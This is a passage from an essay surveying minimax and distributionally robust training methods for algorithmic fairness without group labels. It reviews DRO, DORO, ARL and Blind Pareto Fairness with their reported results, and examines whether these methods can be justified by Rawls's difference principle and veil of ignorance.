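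The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, so losses below the threshold $\eta$ contribute nothing. Squaring the excess above $\eta$ makes the largest losses count most. Hashimoto and colleagues print $2r$ under the root, but the constant here matches the one in *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021).

If eight of ten users have a loss of 0.1 and two have a loss of 0.9, the average loss is 0.26. With a threshold of $\eta = 0.5$, the eight contribute nothing. The other two exceed the threshold by 0.4, which is 0.16 when squared and 0.032 when averaged over all ten users. With $r = 4$, the whole expression comes to 0.9, which is the average loss of the two badly served users, although the calculation uses no group labels. The developer can fix a threshold, train by ordinary gradient descent and then tune the threshold. One weakness is that the result would still be 0.9 if the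 eight well-served users' losses rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that if the worst expected loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below the minimum, so the ceiling continues to hold. The threshold for the loss depends on the retention function, and they concede that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

### A simulation and an autocomplete study

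In their simulation, 1,000 new users from each of two groups arrive every round, and the share of each group that stays equals the model's accuracy on that group. One boundary classifies both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone does no better than chance on the other. ERM initially performs similarly on both groups. After about 300 rounds, its accuracy on whichever group has become the minority collapses in most runs. Under DRO, minority accuracy stays near 0.8.

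The other experiment used 366,361 tweets in two estimated dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Hashimoto and colleagues trained ten autocomplete systems, five with ERM and five with DRO, on mixtures containing 10 to 90 percent African-American English. They collected 1,000 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker retyped ten tweets using one system, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. DRO raised median satisfaction in the minority from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off.

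These numbers are less direct evidence for the method than they appear. The researchers grouped workers by the dialect of the tweets they were assigned, regardless of which dialect the workers spoke. They also inferred how users would leave over time, rather than observing it, by interpolating between the five mixtures and applying the update rule above.

### Outliers look like a minority

The ceiling can be far above the risk of any real group. Suppose a classifier errs on 20 percent of cases and the minimum share is also 20 percent. The worst possible group then consists of exactly the misclassified cases, so its error rate is 100 percent, even if every actual group has an error rate of 20 percent. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the groups DRO protects may not be the ones known to have suffered discrimination, and they call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality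 or admissions.

They also left open what to do about outliers. A mislabeled case has a high loss, just like a member of a badly served minority. Zhai and colleagues found that DRO was unstable and less accurate than ERM on the COMPAS arrest records. DRO became stable once they removed the 1,000 hardest of the 5,049 training cases. When they flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, DRO deteriorated badly again, while ERM barely changed.

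Their remedy, DORO, discards a small share of the highest losses in each batch of training data and applies DRO to the rest. On COMPAS, accuracy for the worst-off group was 68.8 percent with ERM, 67.3 with chi-square DRO and 69.2 with DORO. On the CelebA portraits the figures were 53.9, 67.8 and 68.3, so most of the gain there came from DRO, which also cut average accuracy from 95 to 84 percent. Trimming has to remove noise without removing the people it is meant to help. On CelebA the best share to trim was about 0.5 percent, and the smallest group made up about 0.8 percent of the data.

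In *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) extended the idea to predicting how long patients survive. They corrupted some of the training data and used no group labels in training or validation. They measured how often a model ranks patients' risks in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. On breast cancer data, linear models scored 0.50 for the worst-off group with standard training, 0.57 with chi-square DRO and 0.61 with trimming added. On a second dataset, the scores were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.63, which differ by well within the variation between runs, and the trimmed method predicted survival probabilities less accurately overall than standard training did.

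### Errors that the features can describe

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, deal with outliers by restricting which cases can gain weight. Adversarially reweighted learning (ARL) trains two models against each other. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary receives each person's features $x$ and true outcome $y$, computes a score $f(x,y)$ between 0 and 1, and sets the person's weight in the learner's training to

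$$\lambda(x_i,y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)},$$

where $n$ is the number of people. The adversary adjusts its scores to raise the weighted loss, and the learner adjusts its predictions to lower it. Because the adversary in their experiments was a simple linear model, it could raise the weight of, say, all part-time workers with high incomes, but could not single out mislabeled cases scattered at random. ARL therefore helps a hidden group only if its members have features or outcomes in common.

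The table gives the AUC for the worst-off group. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. MinDiff, in the last column, uses group labels to close gaps between groups.

| Data | ERM | DRO | ARL | MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.835 |
| LSAC (law students) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.645 |

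ARL beat DRO on all three datasets, but its gains over ERM were small, and on COMPAS it did slightly worse than ERM. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that COMPAS has noisy labels and that its groups are hard to identify. A linear model given the features and outcomes could guess a person's race with 61 percent accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90 percent on Adult. But about 86 percent of the people in Adult are white, so always guessing "white" would be nearly as accurate. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels in Adult at random, ARL and DRO did about equally well until the flipped share passed 20 percent, the minimum group size they had set for DRO. Beyond that point DRO's performance dropped sharply, and ARL also got worse with noise.

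### How small a group can be

*Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that DRO gives no weight to people below the threshold. Its method, Blind Pareto Fairness (BPF), keeps the "no unnecessary harm" requirement of minimax Pareto fairness. The user picks a minimum group size $\rho$. An adversary then gives every training case a weight between a small positive number and 1, with an average of $\rho$, and shifts weight toward the cases with the highest losses. Because every weight stays above zero, lowering the loss on the other cases still improves the learner's objective.

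They also proved that blind protection has a limit. For two common losses, cross-entropy and the Brier score, there is a critical group size

$$\rho^* = |Y|\;\mathbb{E}_X\big[\min_y p(y \mid X)\big],$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of possible outcomes. With $\rho$ at or below this size, the best model gives every outcome the same probability for everyone. For a yes-or-no outcome, $\rho^*$ is twice the lowest error rate that any model could achieve.

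Suppose that people with any given features have the usual outcome 85 percent of the time. One possible group combines all the exceptions, 15 percent of the data, with an equal number of people who have the same features and the usual outcome. Within this group the features carry no information about the outcome, so no model can do better than 50 percent accuracy. A model that must protect every possible group of 30 percent has to protect this one, and ends up guessing for everybody. A labeled minority of 10 percent doesn't cause this problem, because nobody chose its members for their unusual outcomes.

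On Adult the critical size is about 30 percent, and the effect on real groups is large. The table shows accuracy by ethnicity, a label that none of the models used, for each method and minimum group size:

| Ethnicity | DRO, 15% | BPF, 15% | DRO, 40% | BPF, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55.5% | 62.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Black | 57.0% | 67.5% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 55.5% | 62.0% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
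| Other | 57.1% | 65.5% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

BPF did less damage than DRO at the smaller size and matched it at the larger. But with either method, trying to protect smaller hypothetical groups made the model much worse for all four actual groups.

The makeup of the worst-off group is also surprising. With a minimum group size of 15 percent on Adult, people with high incomes made up about half of the group BPF identified but less than a quarter of the data. Black people made up 5.6 percent of that group and 9.6 percent of the data. A high loss here means that a person's income is hard to predict, and those people were richer than average.

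Partial information about groups reduces this problem. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the developer has unreliable group labels, such as guesses based on zip code, and some idea of how often they are wrong. The method enforces a fairness condition for every distribution within that margin of error around each labeled group. This set is much smaller than the set of all groups above a minimum size, so the guarantees are tighter.

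### Choosing a model, and closing gaps

Methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose the final model. Zhai and colleagues selected their models using validation data with group labels, after several label-free rules were unsatisfactory. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses group information to select the final model for every method it compares, including those designed to work without it. Such results can overstate what a developer with no group labels would achieve. In stricter tests, Lahoti and colleagues tuned for overall performance, and Kim and colleagues tuned based on the highest losses in validation data without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports gains for the worst-off group without using group labels in training or validation.

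Improving the worst-off group's results does not always narrow the gap between groups. If two groups' error rates fall from 30 and 10 percent to 25 and 2, the worse-off group gains, but the gap grows from 20 points to 23. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods for missing group labels, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that improving the worst case brought groups' true and false positive rates closer together in some experiments but did not improve parity in others. The survey also conflates helping the worst-off group with narrowing the gap, since its formula for Rawlsian fairness minimizes the variance between groups. In the earlier three-model example, that formula would select Z, although Y is better for every group.

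*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) tested ARL on the Adult dataset. ARL had good accuracy, at 86.1 percent, but left sizable gaps between groups of 3.4 percentage points on a measure based on error rates and 14.1 points on one based on rates of positive predictions.

Closing gaps directly can leave the worst-off group no better off, as MinDiff did on two of the three datasets above. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found a starker case in US census survey data. A method that sets a separate decision threshold for each group, to equalize true and false positive rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off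 group. When the method narrowed a gap, its accuracy was within a point of ERM's only 1.7 percent of the time, so an auditor who also looked at accuracy would have rejected nearly all of these models.

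## Whether these methods follow from Rawls's theory

Hashimoto and colleagues presented their training method as a direct application of Rawls, while other researchers attached his name to minimax objectives that had developed independently of his work. Some objections apply only to calling these methods Rawlsian. For example, Rawls may never have meant his principle to apply to a bank's loan model, but the bank might still be right to lower its highest group error. Objections about risk and about how several systems combine count against minimax itself, even if it isn't called Rawlsian.

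### A principle for institutions

Rawls wrote the difference principle for the "basic structure" of society. The Prindle Institute (2026), a US ethics center, lists the parts of this structure as the constitution, an independent judiciary, legally recognized property, the economy and the family. These institutions shape people's prospects from birth, and people can't easily opt out of them. Rawls called his principle "macro," not "micro," and wrote in a 1974 essay that it was not meant for small-scale matters, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. A single credit model looks closer to these small-scale matters than to the basic structure.

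Iason Gabriel of DeepMind replies in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI increasingly shapes how the basic structure works. He argues that where it does, AI systems must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. Scholars of Rawls also disagree about how widely his principles apply. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana apply them to private law, including contracts and torts, and Freeman has defended a similar position.

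Both replies are more convincing for a system that decides welfare payments for a whole country than for an autocomplete program. Neither leads directly to minimax training. If the difference principle governs lending law, a legislature has to ask which lending rules, combined with taxes, schools and other institutions, give the least advantaged the best prospects. The answer might be cheaper public credit or a rule about group error rates.

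### How much risk to accept behind the veil

Someone who accepts the original position as a test for algorithms need not arrive at maximin. Rawls himself wrote that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty." He thought it suited a choice with three features:

- The chooser has no good estimate of how likely the outcomes are.
- The chooser has little to gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
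- The other options could turn out intolerably badly.

Rawls thought the original position had all three features, because the parties make one irrevocable choice that affects their whole lives. Critics have pointed out that most decisions about algorithms do not have all three. Developers usually have estimates of the probabilities. A group's risk is such an estimate, and the group's share of the data indicates how likely a person behind the veil is to belong to it. The gains above the minimum may be large, and many losses are small and reversible. For example, a movie recommender that used maximin would suggest only films the user was almost certain to like, and a betting adviser that used it would never recommend a bet.

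Rawls's conditions for using maximin fit some cases better. Wrong decisions in medicine or sentencing can do grave harm, and a developer without group labels doesn't know how many people belong to each group. But high stakes justify some caution, though not necessarily as much as maximin requires.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that maximin is a bad rule even in the original position. Under maximin, someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane might crash. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever gives the highest average utility. If the loss measures how much a mistake hurts, his rule amounts to ERM. In the earlier example with three groups, it selects model X, while maximin selects Y.

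Hoda Heidari and colleagues took a position between the two in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018). They also imagine a person who might be anyone affected by a model, but this person dislikes risk. The resulting measure of welfare is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u(b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the benefit that person $i$ receives and $u$ is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. Suppose one model gives two people benefits of 1 and 9, and another gives each of them 3. Maximin selects the second. With the square root, the first scores 2 and the second about 1.73, so the first wins. A more cautious function, $u(b) = -1/b$, reverses the result, and as caution increases without limit the ranking approaches that of maximin. The veil of ignorance therefore doesn't determine the training objective until someone adds an assumption about risk.

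Rawls's own principle may survive this objection. In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) defend it against the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who argued that people behind the veil would not choose it. They reply that his models assume that what is rational for an individual is also rational for a collective, which begs the question in favor of utilitarianism. But their argument concerns principles for a whole society, and a developer can't use it to justify a loss function without further argument.

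### The least advantaged and the badly predicted

Rawls identified the least advantaged by their prospects in life, measured in social goods such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Minimax methods identify the worst-off by a model's errors, which can select different people. For example, the worst-off group that Blind Pareto Fairness found in the Adult data included many high earners. Reducing the model's errors for these high earners might be worthwhile, but it wouldn't help the people Rawls had in mind.

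With the wrong definition of the least advantaged, maximin can recommend a bad policy. Suppose members of a mutual insurance company each pay $100 for cover against a loss of $10,000. If the company rejects a member's valid claim, that member loses $10,100, rather than the $10,000 they would have lost without insurance. If such members count as the least advantaged, maximin recommends abolishing the company, even though every member was better off buying the policy at the start.

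Rawls avoided this result by comparing broad social positions "within the normal range" instead of individual bad luck. Minimax with labels such as race or sex mostly avoids it too, because each group's risk averages over its members' good and bad luck. DRO without labels is more vulnerable to it, because its worst possible group may consist of exactly the people the model got wrong.

Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, also objects to groups based on race or sex, because Rawls's "worst off" are those with the least income or wealth. Rawls usually defined them this way, but he wrote in *A Theory of Justice* that where fixed characteristics such as sex or race determine people's basic rights, those characteristics define social positions that the principles must consider. A developer could use this passage to defend group labels, but would still have to show that the groups differ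 in rights or prospects, not only in how well a model predicts their outcomes.

The data also omit some of the people a model affects. A tool that predicts reoffending classifies defendants, but its mistakes also affect future victims of crime, taxpayers who fund unnecessary imprisonment, and anyone who needs to trust the courts. A choice made behind a veil of ignorance would take these people's interests into account, but minimax over defendants does not unless the developer includes those interests in the loss.

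### Fair parts and the whole

Suppose that two systems each distribute some benefit between the same two people. The numbers are only an illustration, with the first person's benefit listed first:

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 3, 3 | 10, 2 |
| System 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 10 |
| Total | 6, 6 | 12, 12 |

Maximin picks the equal option in each system because a minimum of 3 is better than a minimum of 2. Each person ends up with a total of 6, but would have had 12 under the two unequal options.

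Ulrik Franke (2024), who earlier raised the objections about risk and insurance, argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that society as a whole may violate the difference principle even if every algorithm satisfies it. Paseau and Saunders (2015) had already observed more generally, in *Fairness and Aggregation*, that two distributions that are each fair may be unfair when combined, and that two unfair ones may cancel out.

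How much this matters depends on whether the same people lose each time. If system 2 had also offered 10 to the first person and 2 to the second, the unequal options would have added up to 20 and 4, and maximin's 6 and 6 would have been better for the person at the bottom. Write $u_s(i)$ for what person $i$ receives from system $s$. Then

$$\min_i \sum_s u_s(i) \;\ge\; \sum_s \min_i u_s(i).$$

The left side is the total of whoever ends up worst off, and the right side is the sum of each system's minimum. Applying maximin in every system makes the right side as large as possible, so it gives the best guarantee to someone who knows each option's minimum but not who receives it. In the illustration, the guarantee is 6, compared with 4 for the unequal options.

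Real disadvantages often fall on the same people. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* describes a borrower with bad credit who gets a loan at a ruinous interest rate, defaults because of it, and then has even worse credit. Some employers also check credit records, so the same history can keep that person out of a job. In such cases, applying maximin in each system is less likely to backfire, but showing that it has helped requires studying the systems together.

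*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, accepts that applying the principle locally is not enough to make society fair. It suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more. The paper does less to defend minimax training than to return attention to the institutions Rawls wrote about, though it also criticizes the limits of Rawlsian political philosophy.

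### Opportunity before the decision

In Rawls's theory, access to jobs and education falls under fair equality of opportunity, which ranks above the difference principle, so a minimax hiring model applies the wrong principle. Fair equality of opportunity is also hard to apply to hiring models. Falaah Arif Khan, Eleni Manis and Julia Stoyanovich point out in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that it governs people's chances to develop their abilities from childhood on, so an algorithm that scores adult applicants comes too late to equalize those chances.

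Researchers have tried to adapt the principle by judging candidates on talent and motivation while discounting any advantage from a privileged upbringing. If talent and motivation are spread equally across groups, the groups should then have equal success rates. Khan and her coauthors raise two difficulties. First, effort and circumstance are often impossible to separate. For example, a gifted child in a circus family practices hard, the family responds with more training, and the child practices harder still. Second, employers need people who can do the job now, even if others could have done it had they been raised differently. The bandit definition, which no longer carries Rawls's name, avoids both difficulties by taking applicants' present quality as given, but this brings it closer to formal equality of opportunity.

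A decision made now can still create later opportunities. Khan and her coauthors imagine a law firm that shortlists every certified paralegal who applies, draws lots to decide whom to interview, and trains the people it hires. The firm gets qualified staff without working out how much of each person's record is deserved. This is probably the closest a single employer can come to Rawls's principle, and it doesn't require comparing group risks.

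Basic liberties rank higher still, and a model can violate them even when its error rates look fair. If a hiring system infers disability from applicants' membership in online groups, people have a reason not to join such groups or discuss their condition. Khan and her coauthors consider this unjust because it restricts freedom of speech and association.

### Racism, sexism and the size of the gap

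Silva also argues that Rawls's theory is the wrong tool for addressing racist and sexist outputs, such as those of an Amazon recruiting system that favored men. Rawls's ideal theory describes a just society, and his nonideal theory describes how to reach one. On Silva's reading, the nonideal theory may permit a particular injustice to continue if removing it would not bring society closer to the ideal. Neither part explains structural power, the rules and habits by which some groups keep an advantage over others. Silva prefers the work of the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who emphasized discussions in which members of a group compare their experiences. For example, people denied parole may each blame bad luck until they compare cases and notice a pattern.

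The first half of this argument goes too far. Rawls treated the injustice of racial discrimination as a fixed point that any acceptable theory had to fit, and his principles of equal liberty and fair opportunity rule out much of what worries critics of biased algorithms. A theory can also condemn an injustice without requiring its immediate removal whatever the consequences. The second half has merit, because Rawls gives no procedure for discovering whom a system harms, and minimax training with labels protects only the groups the developer lists. The discussions Young valued could help decide which groups to list, so her approach can supplement minimax training as well as compete with it.

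Silva criticizes Anna Katrine Jørgensen and Anders Søgaard for applying the difference principle to race and gender. Their own objection to Rawls is that he tolerates too much inequality. They give the example of a Danish speech recognizer trained on speech from people aged 20 to 30 in the largest cities, which works well for young city dwellers and very badly for others. Developers defend such products by arguing that quick progress with early users will eventually benefit everyone. Jørgensen and Søgaard reply that these benefits often fail to arrive, and they would require roughly equal performance across groups.

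Minimax training on all Danish speakers would not favor that recognizer, because its highest group risk is very high. The loophole arises when developers accept a promise of later improvement in place of a low measured risk. Requiring equal performance closes it, but no group does better under equal error than under minimax, and some may do worse. Jørgensen and Søgaard argue more convincingly that performance gaps themselves drive people away. Hashimoto and colleagues' model covers only users who leave because of their own group's risk. If users also leave because the product falls short of what others have led them to expect, the size of the gap matters too.

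### More careful appeals to Rawls

Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, argue that minimax fairness follows from Rawls's theory. Both work at the Dutch bank ING and use credit as their example. They compare algorithmic fairness to political philosophy before Rawls, which had many definitions of justice and no agreed reason to choose among them. They argue that the veil of ignorance provides that reason, because everyone behind it would accept maximin, which for a predictive model means minimizing the largest errors.

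Much of their argument holds without Rawls. Equalizing outcomes between groups requires knowing the groups, may make one group worse off without helping another, and can create new gaps along an attribute nobody checked. The derivation from Rawls is weaker. Harsanyi's objection applies to it directly, and their formal definition doesn't match the method. They call a model fair if it makes no more systematic errors for any subgroup than for the others. Read literally, this is equal-error fairness, which would select Z in the three-model example. They also expect people with large systematic errors to be mostly vulnerable, but the high earners in the Adult data show that this isn't always true.

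Buijsman (2023) uses Rawls more modestly, to help choose among fairness measures that no model can satisfy all at once. Under this proposal, a developer should identify the most vulnerable group and then use the measure that affects it most. For instance, if poor families suffer most from unjustified refusals of credit, the lender should compare refusal rates among applicants who would repay. If unaffordable loans do more damage, it should look at how often the model approves people who will default. The developer identifies vulnerable people by their situation in life before training a model, and so avoids confusing them with people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

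Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, distinguish the just distribution from the mistakes a system makes in pursuing it. Suppose justice requires a loan for everyone who would repay. A model will wrongly refuse some of these people, and the paper treats algorithmic fairness as a matter of how such departures from the just distribution are spread. This describes error-based methods better than the difference principle does, because an error rate measures wrong decisions rather than a group's share of social goods. But a developer could still minimize the largest burden of error, equalize the burdens or reduce their total, so choosing minimax needs a separate argument.
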